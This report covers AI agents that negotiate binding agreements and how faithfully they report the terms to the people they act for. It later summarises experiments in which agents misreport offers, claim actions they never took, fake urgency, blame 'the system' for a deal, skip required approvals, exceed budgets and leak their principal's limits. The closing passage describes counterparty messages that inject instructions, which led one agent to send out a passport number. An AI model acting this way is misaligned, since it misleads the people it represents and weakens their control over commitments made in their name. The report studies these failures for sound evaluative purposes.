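# Keeping agreements between AI agents readable and accurate for the people they bind

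## How software agents make agreements that bind people

An AI agent is a software system that acts for someone. It searches, sends messages, buys and sells, usually with a large language model choosing each step. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define such agents as systems that pursue goals "on behalf of human principals", including by negotiating and transacting. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Lawyers and economists were using the term long before AI for anyone who sends somebody else to do business in their name. The counterparty is the other side in the negotiation, which may be a person, a company or that company's own agent. Once the two sides settle on terms, the principals have to deliver the goods and pay for them.

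Companies already trade through AI agents. In late November 2026, an agent for the Russian fertiliser producer PhosAgro bought 100 tonnes of a chemical reagent from an agent for India's Pharcos for more than 30 million rupees, about $322,596 (Chugueva, *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, 2026). The sale was a showpiece at a conference at the headquarters of Sber, the bank whose platform carried the deal, so it is poor evidence of how common such deals are. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes more routine use by Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, which run AI negotiators on binding supplier deals at a volume no human team could manage.

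The principal takes no part in these exchanges and will rarely read them in full. Instead, the principal receives a short account of the result and relies on it to budget, order and pay, so the account is useful only if it matches the commitment.

### From instruction to report

A negotiation starts with an instruction in ordinary words. A person or program must then turn this into a mandate, the recorded limits within which the agent may commit its principal. On GigaCowork, the Sber product in which companies set up their agents, staff describe the task in plain language, choose which documents and systems the agent may use, and decide when it must check with a human (regional news agency Псковское агентство информации, *Сбер научил ИИ-агентов договариваться и заключать сделки*, 2026). A shopper's mandate can be just a spending limit. Under a Walmart scheme planned for November 2026, customers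 either approve each purchase their agent makes or let it spend up to a set amount (Сизов, *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway*, 2026).

Some limits on an agent are written in code, and others only in the instructions given to the model. MIT IDE's *How MIT students taught AI agents to trade* describes a prototype market, built by students, in which each product has hard-coded guardrails and a separate written prompt that shapes how the agent reasons and argues. Code can block an offer outside the limits, but a language model may misread its prompt or drift from it over a long exchange.

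In the MIT market, a seller's agent then makes a proposal, buyers' agents respond with counterproposals, and each pair negotiates until they agree or walk away. PhosAgro's purchase was similar, according to Sber's description in ПРАЙМ's *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026). The buyer's agent asked the supplier's agent for a quotation, and the two agreed on the price, batch size and other delivery terms. Bank identification and digital signatures let each company check who was negotiating and for whom.

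Agents can negotiate and close deals in free text. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees over the office chat system for a week. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with no set format for offers and no human sign-off. One agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bicycle, another offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

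The alternative is a structured message, made of named fields and values that software can process, such as price, quantity and expiry date. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) sets out a bargaining format in which every offer must contain four fields: a task identifier, the turn number, the proposed share of each item, and the turn at which bargaining has to end. An acceptance gives the task, the turn and a reference to an earlier offer, but no terms, so anyone who wants to know what the parties agreed must look up that offer.

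The transcript is the full record of those messages, including much that nobody agreed to, such as opening prices, rejected counteroffers and small talk. Somebody has to use it to make the agreement record, which is the stored data, code or text that fixes what the parties agreed. This used to be clerical work. Andrey Belevtsev, who heads technology at Sber, told the conference that employees using the new system no longer have to copy agreed terms from correspondence into a contract by hand, as Псковское агентство информации reported. That saves time, but it also removes a person who would have read both documents.

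Last, the agent or another program gives the principal a rendering, a human-readable version of the agreement record. A rendering may be complete or a summary, and a busy principal will often get one or two sentences.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol settles and leaves open

Agents from different makers need shared conventions before they can exchange anything. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that provides them. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to a neutral host, the Agentic AI Foundation, as A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced. More than 150 organisations support the standard.

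*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the standard as four objects. An Agent Card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that gives an agent's identity, skills, network address and required login method. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a current state. A Message consists of parts, each of which is text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data. An Artifact is whatever the task produced. Each agent sees the other's card, the task and the states the task passes through, but not the other's model, memory or plans.

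Using A2A, a bakery's agent could find a mill's agent, open a task, send a message containing a price and receive notice that the mill's agent needs more information. The task state "completed" means that the work has ended. A2A does not specify the terms of an agreement or what they mean. Albayaydh and Zhao also object that A2A specifies transport and discovery but does not address whether a negotiation is efficient, fair or open to manipulation. They therefore add their bargaining format on top of A2A.

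Two programs can exchange a field correctly and still interpret it differently. Suppose the mill's agent sends structured data with an entry that sets the maximum quarterly price increase at 5%. A2A delivers the entry intact, but the entry doesn't specify which price the percentage applies to. Starting from $0.90, three increases bring the price to $1.035 if each is 5% of the starting price, or to about $1.042 if each is 5% of the price in force at the time. One program could later issue an invoice that differs from the one the other expects, even though both stored the same entry and followed the protocol.

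Extensions to A2A can supply the missing definitions. AP2, an extension for payments, defines fields for details such as whether a purchase must be refundable and when the shopper's authorisation expires, and agents that adopt it share those definitions. Two agents trading flour would need similar definitions for price increases, renewal and notice.

### The flour contract

The example from here on is an invented agreement between a bakery and a mill, each with its own agent. It is short enough to remember, and it contains several terms that a brief summary would tend to leave out.

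```
buyer              the bakery
seller             the mill
quantity           500 kg of flour a month
starting price     $0.90 per kg
term               1 January 2027 to 31 December 2027
price increase     up to 5% of the price then in force,
                   at the start of each later quarter,
                   at the mill's choice
renewal            12 months, unless notice by 1 November 2027
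minimum purchase   400 kg a month;
                   any shortfall charged at half price
late payment       1.5% a month on payments
                   more than 14 days late
```

The $0.90 price is fixed for only three months. If the mill applies the full increase on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, the price rises to $0.945, then about $0.992, then about $1.042. The year's 6,000 kg would cost $5,818.67, compared with $5,400 at a constant $0.90.

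A bakery that takes only 300 kg in a slow month pays for that amount, plus half price for the 100 kg by which it missed the minimum purchase. At the starting price, the shortfall adds $45. The late charge is smaller, at $6.75 a month on a monthly bill of $450.

The larger sum comes from renewal. If no one gives notice by 1 November 2027, the contract continues to the end of 2028. A bakery that wanted no flour in that second year would still owe half price on 400 kg every month. Even at $0.90 per kg, that is $180 a month, or $2,160 for the year.

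The bakery's agent negotiates these terms, accepts them and reports to the owner: "500 kg of flour a month at $0.90, for one year."

### Where meaning can be lost

An agreement can go wrong before the first offer if the mandate doesn't match what the principal wants. Suppose the bakery's owner never wants to pay more than a dollar a kilo. Someone enters $1.00 in the mandate's maximum price field, but the software compares that figure only with the starting price in each offer. An offer that starts at $0.90 passes, and by October the mill may be charging $1.04, even though every program involved has worked as its designers intended.

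Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents learned people's preferences. Employees brought in books to give away, talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and had agents trade on their behalf. Each person also ranked ten books, and so did their agent. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about people, and less because of how they traded. In the earlier Project Deal, where the interviews lasted under ten minutes, one participant ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned.

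Principals may not notice a poor result, either, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent did its job. Anthropic re-ran that market with a weaker model representing some people. The weaker model sold the folding bicycle for $38, while the stronger one sold it to the same buyer for $65. Participants rated the fairness of the weaker model's deals at 4.06 and the stronger model's at 4.05, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

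Losses at this stage are hard to audit because one of the two things being compared exists only in a person's mind. Once the agents start talking, a checker can compare documents. The subject here is what happens from then on, between the transcript and the agreement record, and between that record and the rendering.

Albayaydh and Zhao encountered the first of these by accident. They had a small language model bargain with itself in free text 30 times, and used a program to identify agreements by searching for the word ACCEPT on a line of its own. The program counted three negotiations as failures, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that two had ended in real agreements. In one, the agent stated the agreed split but never wrote ACCEPT. In the other, it wrote ACCEPT on the same line as the numbers. The third negotiation was confused, with an agent accepting its own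 counteroffer.

In a separate auction test, the program took the first number in each reply as the bid. When a model had numbered its reasoning steps, the program recorded a step number as the price. This error is worse than missing an agreement, because someone will probably notice a missed agreement when no flour arrives, while a wrong number may go straight into the invoices.

These programs were crude and read the output of small models, so their error rates should not be applied to a commercial platform. The same kinds of error could still occur there, because any system that turns conversation into data has to decide which words are terms of the agreement. Structured messages remove much of the guesswork, and in the same experiments the program read them reliably. But they protect only the terms that have a field. If the mill's agent promises delivery on Tuesdays in a text message,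 and the agreement record has no field for delivery days, the promise is recorded only in the transcript.

Even a perfect agreement record can have a bad rendering. The bakery agent's sentence states the quantity, starting price and initial term correctly but omits the price increases, renewal, minimum purchase and late charge. Experiments have measured how often real agents report this badly, and whether the sentence or the record binds the bakery is a legal question. Either way, an owner who works from that sentence will budget $5,400 for the year and has no reason to put 1 November in the calendar.

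## Setting the standard for a faithful rendering

The bakery agent's sentence, "500 kg of flour a month at $0.90, for one year", would pass a simple accuracy check because every figure in it appears in the agreement record. A standard needs two parts to catch the sentence's faults.

A rendering is sound if everything it says follows from the agreement record. It is complete if a reader can learn every material term from it. A material term is one that could change the principal's decision to agree, or what they later owe or receive. A faithful rendering is both sound and complete, and each part has a ratio:

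```
soundness    = true statements / all statements
completeness = material terms conveyed / all material terms
```

"True" here means true of the record. A rendering can soundly include the fact that flour could cost about $1.04 per kg by October, even if nobody wrote that figure into the contract, because it follows from the starting price and the 5% rule. Including a promise of Tuesday deliveries is unsound if the promise never reached the record, even if the mill's agent made it. A faithful rendering therefore can't correct errors or omissions in the record.

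Researchers who study summaries use the same ratios under other names. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, then split the summaries into single facts. They define "completeness" as the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary conveys, and "faithfulness", which this report calls soundness, as the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports. GPT-5 scored 81.7% on completeness and 96.4% on faithfulness.

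Soundness is the easier of the two to check, since a checker can look for support for each sentence. But a soundness check can miss omissions because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, an omitted fact leaves nothing in the summary to verify. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) treat a summary sentence as consistent with its source even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details. That is sensible for measuring soundness, but the bakery's agent would get a perfect score if this were the only measure.

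Even soundness depends on how literally one reads. Taken phrase by phrase, the agent's three statements are all true, so soundness is 100%. But an owner would take "at $0.90, for one year" to mean that the price holds all year and the contract then ends, and the record supports neither. On that reading, only the quantity is supported, and soundness drops to 33%. According to *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), news previews can mislead in the same way when missing background gives readers a different understanding than the full story would. Because people will spend money based on a rendering, soundness should be judged by what a reasonable reader would conclude from its words.

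### What the one-line report hides

The flour contract has seven terms besides the names of the parties, and the agent's report conveys three of them: quantity, starting price and length. The report's completeness is therefore 3/7, or 43%.

If the mill makes every price increase the contract permits, the year's flour costs $418.67 more than the $5,400 an owner would budget from the report. Missing the notice date costs more. The bakery would owe at least $2,160 for a second year even if it bought nothing, since the mill can raise the price and nothing in the contract lowers it. If the price carries over into 2028 and the mill keeps raising it by the full 5% every quarter, the bakery would owe about $2,829 for that year.

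The 43% figure doesn't reflect these differences because it counts every term equally. Adding either the late charge or the renewal would raise completeness to 57%, even though the late charge could cost the owner $6.75 and the renewal $2,160. Material terms should therefore be weighted by how much they could cost someone who doesn't know about them.

| Term left out | What happens | Cost | Share of total |
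|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | no notice by 1 November, no flour bought in 2028 | $2,160.00 | 82.1% |
| Price increases | the mill applies all three in full | $418.67 | 15.9% |
| Minimum purchase | one month at 300 kg | $45.00 | 1.7% |
| Late charge | one month's charge on a $450 bill | $6.75 | 0.3% |

Any rendering needs the quantity, starting price and length. The table omits them because they jointly produce the $5,400 and have no separate cost.

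The weights depend on what the bakery does. If it orders only 300 kg in each of four summer months, the minimum purchase costs $180 instead of $45. The $2,160 depends on both the renewal and minimum purchase terms, since an unwanted renewal would cost this bakery nothing without the minimum purchase. The table lists the whole sum under renewal because the notice date is the part the owner can act on.

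### Eight kinds of gap

Researchers have sorted the errors in summaries and simplified texts into types. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) sorts them by the linguistic level at which they occur, such as within a single statement or in the link between two sentences. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has ten categories for summaries of financial texts, including wrong numbers, reversed negations and omitted qualifiers. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) has four for simplified insurance clauses: invented facts, omissions, inconsistent terms and statements that conflict with the source. For an agreement that binds someone, it helps to separate eight types of error.

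| Gap | In the record | In the rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | late charge of 1.5% a month | nothing about late payment |
| Wrong value | increases of up to 5% a quarter | "up to 5% a year" |
| Softened duty | minimum purchase of 400 kg a month | "the bakery may buy 400 kg a month" |
| Lost condition or exception | late charge only after 14 days | "late payments cost 1.5% a month" |
| Lost deadline | notice by 1 November 2027 | "notice will stop the renewal" |
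| Undefined reference | flour to match the mill's Specification B (an extra term, for illustration) | "flour to Specification B", with no copy attached |
| Combined effect | renewal and minimum purchase | both terms, but not the $2,160 they can cost together |
| Misleading emphasis | $0.90 for three months, then possible increases | "Only $0.90 per kg to start!", with the increases in the last line |

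A rendering with either of the last two faults can still score 100% on both ratios if a checker goes through it term by term. The remedy for combined effects is to list the consequence as a separate material term, such as "missing the notice date costs at least $2,160". Emphasis is harder to count, and the best test is probably to ask readers what they think they have agreed to.

### Which gaps are common

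In most studies of legal summaries, AI models leave out more than they invent. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 civil rights lawsuits. They compared the results with legal experts' summaries, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, conveyed 55.3% of the checklist information in the expert summaries, although its prompt had defined every item. Of the checklist information it gave, 66.6% matched the experts'. The rest wasn't necessarily false, because a true detail that the expert had left out also counted as a mismatch.

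The models handled filing dates well but did badly on rarer items such as settlements. When models instead went through the documents in chunks and extracted the checklist items, coverage rose by 28 points on average, so they could find much of what their summaries had omitted. These models are from 2025, and current ones may do better. The scores are less informative than the pattern that precision exceeded coverage by at least 10 points for 10 of the 12 models.

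Simplified insurance clauses show the same tendency. Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo simplify 297 clauses, and five law students marked the legal errors. Baral (2026) reanalyzed the data in *LexFlip* and reports that omission was the most frequent type of error. The number of words a clause lost in simplification predicted the students' ratings better than any similarity or entailment measure Baral tried, except a language model prompted to act as a judge.

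A flawed summary can be hardest to catch when it gets the main point right. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a summary of a Korean Supreme Court case. The summary correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void but left out the evidence for that finding and the court's criticism of the lower court, and the model being tested accepted it. The paper's label for this failure, "directionally correct, materially incomplete", also fits the bakery agent's sentence.

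Omission isn't the main error everywhere, though. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) asked four models to extract 41 types of clause from 510 commercial contracts. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 each got the content wrong in about 52% of the clauses they had correctly found, but they tended to err in opposite directions. Of Qwen's errors, 23.7% were missing conditions, such as a non-compete clause without its "within 50 miles". Of GPT-5.2's, 21.0% were conditions that the contract didn't contain. An invented condition can be as expensive as a lost one, because a company that wrongly believes its liability is capped may take risks it can't afford.

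The same study is the best evidence on which terms models get wrong. Depending on the model, 65% to 74% of the extracted amounts and obligations contradicted the contract, compared with 29% to 35% of the dates and periods. For every model, most of the contradictions were errors of scope, in which the model extracted the wrong aspect of a clause. The percentages should be treated with caution because a single language model did all the scoring, nobody checked its verdicts against a lawyer's, and it had to fail any answer that left out an exception. The ranking is more dependable, since all four models did far worse on amounts and obligations than on dates. For the flour contract, this suggests that a rendering that mentions the notice date will probably state it correctly, and that the greater danger is omitting it.

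There is less evidence on how often models soften duties, but Baral showed that standard measures of text similarity can easily miss such an error. He made small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may", and scored the results. One popular measure gave the edited sentences 0.982, on a scale where an identical sentence scores 1 and an unrelated statute scores 0.193. A rendering's similarity to the record therefore does not show that it is accurate.

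Even recent models can misread a clause when they aren't given the definitions of its terms. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit. A separate clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly when given only the reporting clause, and correctly when also given the definition. Across 6,529 questions about contracts, its estimated error rate without definitions was 13.2%.

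Supplying the definition helped less than one might expect. In a sample of 1,500 questions weighted toward the harder ones, it corrected 163 of 320 wrong answers but made 83 right answers wrong. These numbers are rough because models wrote both the questions and the answer key. When two other models checked the key on 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with it on only 13.

The flour contract could be misread in a similar way. "Shortfall" means the amount below 400 kg, but an owner who reads only "you pay half price on any shortfall" would naturally count from the 500 kg on order. For a 300 kg month, they would expect to pay an extra $90, when the actual charge is $45.

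Models also have difficulty working out the combined effect of clauses. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested models on 58 scenarios under each of ten insurance contracts. Some policies had no exclusion for drugs or alcohol, so the ordinary death benefit remained payable after a death involving intoxication. Many models answered that the insurer would refuse the claim or that the policy didn't address it. To answer correctly, a model had to read the general promise to pay and notice that no exception applied. Clauses can also conflict. The examples in *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) include contracts that set different deadlines in different sections, and a rendering that gives only one of those deadlines hides the conflict from readers.

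The evidence on emphasis is older and comes from other kinds of text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that summaries of product reviews and news interviews differed from the source in overall tone in about 22% of cases. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems.

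None of these experiments had an agent report on a deal it had negotiated itself, which could add errors of its own.

### Who decides what is material

Testing a report for completeness requires a list of material terms, and the agent that wrote the report is a poor choice to write that list. If it wrongly judges a renewal clause unimportant, the clause will be missing from both the report and the list.

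Lawyers are better able to judge, but they disagree with each other. The five law students scored each simplified clause from 1 to 10 for how well it kept its legal meaning, and any two of them gave the same score only 26% of the time. On 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. The students saw each clause without the rest of its contract, which probably increased the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues found milder disagreement about ordinary conversations. Where a model had been inconsistent about whether a fact was important, pairs of human judges had an agreement score of 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

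The answer also depends on which party is reading. For *What to Read in a Contract?* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022), legal experts compared the importance of about 293,000 pairs of sentences from leases. They did this separately for tenants and landlords because each needs to review different rights and duties. In the flour contract, the minimum purchase guarantees the mill income but is a risk to the bakery.

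A standard checklist would make the decision more consistent, but it would miss things. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside their 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts each.

A more practical approach is for the principal to set a sum of money in the mandate before negotiations begin. Any term that could change what they pay or receive by more than that sum is material. If the bakery's owner chooses $50, the price increases and the renewal both qualify. The minimum purchase doesn't qualify if the bakery buys only 300 kg in one month, which would cost it $45, but does if the bakery closes for a month, which would cost it $180. The late charge qualifies only if the bakery habitually pays late, since a month's charge on each of 12 bills comes to $81. The calculation should use the worst case the principal could plausibly face, which the bakery's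 owner can estimate better than any lawyer or model can.

Some terms matter for reasons other than money. A promise to buy only from one mill, or permission for the mill to share the bakery's order data, could change an owner's mind whatever the price. A short fixed list can cover such terms.

The list should also include unusual terms, even those that involve little money. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models had to predict hidden terms in 119 recent commercial contracts from the rest of the text. All six failed on the same five contracts, where the hidden clause reversed a usual market practice or legal rule. A person reading a short report must also guess at what it leaves out, and will tend to assume the usual arrangement. Omitting a standard term does less harm because that guess will often be right.

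### Whether a complete rendering must be as long as the contract

An obvious objection is that a rendering with every material term in it will be as long as the contract, and the principal won't read that either. For the flour contract the first half is true. A complete version might read:

> This contract is for 500 kg of flour a month from 1 January to 31 December 2027, starting at $0.90 per kg. At the start of April, July and October the mill may raise the price by up to 5%, so the full 6,000 kg will cost between $5,400 and $5,818.67. In any month when you take less than 400 kg, you pay half price on the difference. Payments more than 14 days late cost an extra 1.5% a month. The contract renews for 12 months unless one side gives notice by 1 November 2027. If you miss that date, 2028 will cost you at least $2,160 even if you buy nothing.

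This rendering is about 110 words long, and the record is about 80. The extra words mostly state consequences that the owner would otherwise have to calculate. The upper figure of $5,818.67 also shows that the 5% increases compound, since simple increases would come to $5,805.

Most commercial contracts are much longer than this one, and much of their text deals with matters such as how to address a notice or which copy counts as an original. Little of that is material to most principals, so a complete rendering can be far shorter than the document. The cost weights also help when space is tight:

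> This agreement covers 500 kg of flour a month for 2027, starting at $0.90 per kg and rising by up to 5% a quarter. It renews for 2028 unless you give notice by 1 November 2027, and renewal costs at least $2,160 even if you buy nothing. Charges for small orders and late payment also apply.

This conveys five of the seven terms, or 71%. Measured by the costs in the earlier table, it covers 98% of what the agent's sentence left out. It is incomplete because it mentions the last two charges without giving their amounts, but it tells the owner what to ask about, and a layered layout could show the details with one tap.

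The objection holds for a contract with 60 material terms. No short version of it can be faithful, however well written, so a short version should state that it is partial and how many material terms it leaves out. The owner could also limit the mandate in advance, so that the agent may not accept a contract with more than ten material terms until a person has read it.

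## What negotiation experiments show about agents' reports to their users

The experiments on legal and insurance summaries tested how well a model describes a text that someone else wrote. An agent reporting on its own deal must also keep track of which offers are still open and what it has already told its user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents get these reports wrong. In its experiment, PRESENT, pairs of agents bargained 11,200 times, half the time with a user to report to and half without.

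### How PRESENT works

The agents played seven games. In three they haggled over the price of one item, such as a used car. In the others they split $100, negotiated an engineer's hourly rate and contract length, or divided a small stock of goods. Each side had private values that determined its score for any deal.

In half the runs, both agents received those values in writing and bargained without users. In the other half, one agent had to learn the values by asking its user, who was played by another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

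The user gives instructions before the first offer, and the agent can ask the user questions at any turn. The user never sees what the two agents write to each other, so the user learns about the bargaining only from their own agent. When the agent accepts a proposal, the user must approve it. If the user refuses, the bargaining continues.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, then read all the messages and flagged misconduct. It counted a report as misreporting if it contradicted the messages between the agents or left out an important alternative. For example, an agent misreports if it tells its user that the other side offered $52 when the offer was $48. GPT-5.6 Sol also flagged claims of actions the agent never took and false urgency, such as a two-minute deadline in a game with no time limit.

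| Model acting as agent | Misreporting | Claimed an action it never took | False urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.1% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4.9% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
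| Average | 13.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Each figure is the share of runs with a user in which the behaviour occurred at least once. Haiku 4.5 raises the misreporting average considerably; the other seven models average 8.3%. Some of the false reports pushed the user toward a deal. In one sale, the agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

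### The ball that nobody offered

In one of the games, players divide books, hats and balls. Pan and colleagues reproduce a run in which the other side's agent proposed that the user take both hats and its own side take three books and the ball. The user's agent wrongly reported that the user would get both hats and the ball. That split was worth seven points to the user, who told the agent to accept.

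While accepting, the agent wrote in its private reasoning that it had misdescribed the proposal and needed to correct this. It did not do so in its next message to the user. Instead, it said that it had negotiated a deal that included the ball, that "the system" was asking for confirmation of something different, and that the user should say whether to approve the deal "as I negotiated it".

A piece of fixed code prevented the mistake from going through by attaching the actual proposal to the request for approval. The user saw that the ball was missing and refused. The real split was worth six points. Without the attachment, the user would have had only the agent's account, which had already led them to say yes.

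The agent's later reasoning suggests that this was a mistake, although it looks like a cover-up. By the time it asked for approval, the agent was treating its own earlier message to the user as the record of what it had accepted. When it compared that message with the real proposal, it concluded that the proposal was the altered version. An agent that bases each report on its previous ones can repeat a single error up to and including the approval request. This is a good reason to produce the final rendering from the agreement record rather than from the agent's recollection of the talks.

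### What raises and lowers the rate

Some users will approve whatever their agent brings them. Pan and colleagues simulated this with a passive user who answers every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Misconduct of any kind toward the user fell from 14.3% of runs to 8.6%. In one of these runs, the agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system" for finalizing it.

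Users who gave real instructions got payouts 13.7% higher on average than agents bargaining alone, while passive users did no better than those agents. Users who briefed their agent at the start and then stayed silent got about half that gain, 7.0%, and misconduct occurred in 8.8% of their runs.

Misreporting had almost no correlation with the user's payout (0.03, where 0 means no relationship), so Pan and colleagues treat it as a failure rather than a bargaining tactic. In their setting, fixed code showed the user the real terms before any deal closed. A false report is more likely to cost money when the agent's message is all the user sees.

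The researchers also tested two variations, on fewer models and games, that bear on how people might supervise an agent. When they removed the approval step, misconduct toward the user dropped from 13.4% of runs to 4.3%. An agent describes the deal when it asks for approval, so removing that step gives it fewer chances to misdescribe the deal. The drop therefore doesn't show that asking for approval makes agents less honest. In the other variation, the user could read the messages between the agents. Misconduct stayed at 13.9%, so access to the transcript did not by itself make the reports more accurate, and it helps only if someone compares the transcript with the report.

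Agents also misdescribed things to each other, and the share of runs with misconduct toward the counterparty rose from 2.6% to 5.5% when they had a user. One agent said that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000, when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Another agent's user described a goal as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterparty that it was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues count overstated positions separately, since overstating a position can be a legitimate tactic, but such statements make the transcript an unreliable guide to what the user wanted.

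### How far to trust these figures

A language model did the marking. To choose it, one researcher hand-labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations and compared those labels with the labels from four candidate models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.898 on individual turns and 0.839 on whole negotiations, on a measure that has a maximum of 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The next best candidates scored below 0.6 on both. Twenty negotiations are a small test, and another person might have labelled some turns differently.

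The judge, the simulated user and the two agents with the lowest misreporting rates all belong to the GPT-5.6 family. A blind spot shared by these models could make the two agents' rates look too low, but it would have to be enormous to explain the difference between 1.3% and 46.0%. The choice of simulated user seems to matter less. In two of the games, with three models as agents, misreporting occurred in 13.0% of runs when Terra played the user, 11.7% when Sol did and 15.5% when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human users, who may ask more or fewer questions than a simulated one.

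A larger problem with applying the results to contracts is that the agents had little to report. In most of the games they settle one price or divide three kinds of goods, and no game has anything like a renewal clause. The judge looked for omitted alternatives, such as a better offer that was still available, and not for omitted terms, so it might well have passed the bakery agent's "500 kg of flour a month at $0.90, for one year". PRESENT therefore provides a good deal of evidence about false statements but very little about incomplete ones, and 13.0% is probably too low an estimate of how often reports on real contracts would fall short of faithful.

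### Bad deals, unauthorised deals and misdescribed deals

An agent's report can be accurate or inaccurate whether the deal is good or bad. Most negotiation experiments measure the quality of the deal or the agent's obedience, and their results are easily mistaken for evidence about reports. The flour contract shows how these measures differ from the accuracy of a report.

| Failure | Example | What a checker must compare |
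|---|---|---|
| Bad deal | the agent agrees to $0.90 per kg when the mill would have taken $0.86 | the deal and the best deal available |
| Unauthorised deal | the mandate rules out automatic renewal, and the agent accepts it | the deal and the mandate |
| Misdescribed deal | the agent reports "at $0.90, for one year" | the report and the agreement record |

The bad deal in this table costs the bakery about $240 over the year, and the bakery couldn't detect it from its own documents because only the mill knows its lowest price. The bakery does have written evidence of the other two failures.

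### Agents that exceed their authority

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent bargained the seller down from about $1,000 and bought the phone for $900. A report that mentioned only the discount of about 10% would have been true, but the buyer most needed to know that the phone was $400 over budget.

The models in that experiment are now old. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that GPT-3.5 and Qwen-7B accepted deals above their budget in more than 10% of cases. All the models stayed within budget when the budget was high, so the overspending occurred when the limit made a deal harder to reach.

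In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested newer models against the duties that American law imposes on human agents, such as loyalty, obedience and keeping confidences. In the test, called SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates refunds, hospital bills, job offers, private sales and the like. Scripts control the principal and the counterparty's economic choices, so every model faces the same situation. Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, through 1,435 scenarios each, and they reached 13,755 agreements in total.

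Each mandate has two limits. A similar mandate for the bakery would let its agent accept prices up to $0.90 per kg on its own, require it to ask the owner about prices between $0.90 and $1.00, and forbid it from accepting anything higher. Asking uses one of the agent's turns but carries no other penalty.

Agents breached at least one duty in 48% of the 13,755 agreements. The rate ranged from 18% for the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, to 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is small enough to run on a phone. The most common breach was telling the other side the principal's limit, which happened in about 34% of episodes, averaged across the models. Agents skipped a required approval in about 12% of episodes and agreed to something beyond the principal's limit in about 5%, so a breach in this count is often not an unauthorised deal.

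When an agent reveals its client's limit, the client usually gets a bad deal. In one scenario, a broadband company had offered a customer a credit of $140. The customer's agent replied that its client would settle for $165 but would complain to the regulator if the company didn't offer at least $145. They settled at $145. Liu's scripted counterparty always exploits such leaks, and more aggressively than today's language models do, so the benchmark shows close to the largest loss that disclosure can cause.

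In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements reached after that, 13% met only the old limit, and another 2% met neither. If the bakery's owner lowered the ceiling from $1.00 to $0.95 during the talks, an agent still following the old limit could accept $0.98. Its report could state that price correctly, but the deal would still exceed the owner's new ceiling.

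Counterparties can cause breaches deliberately. In some scenarios, the counterparty's message included an instruction to the agent, such as to accept at once or hand over identity details. Depending on the model, agents complied in 5% to 57% of those episodes. One agent sent a customer's passport number and home address in reply to a message presented as an automated compliance check.

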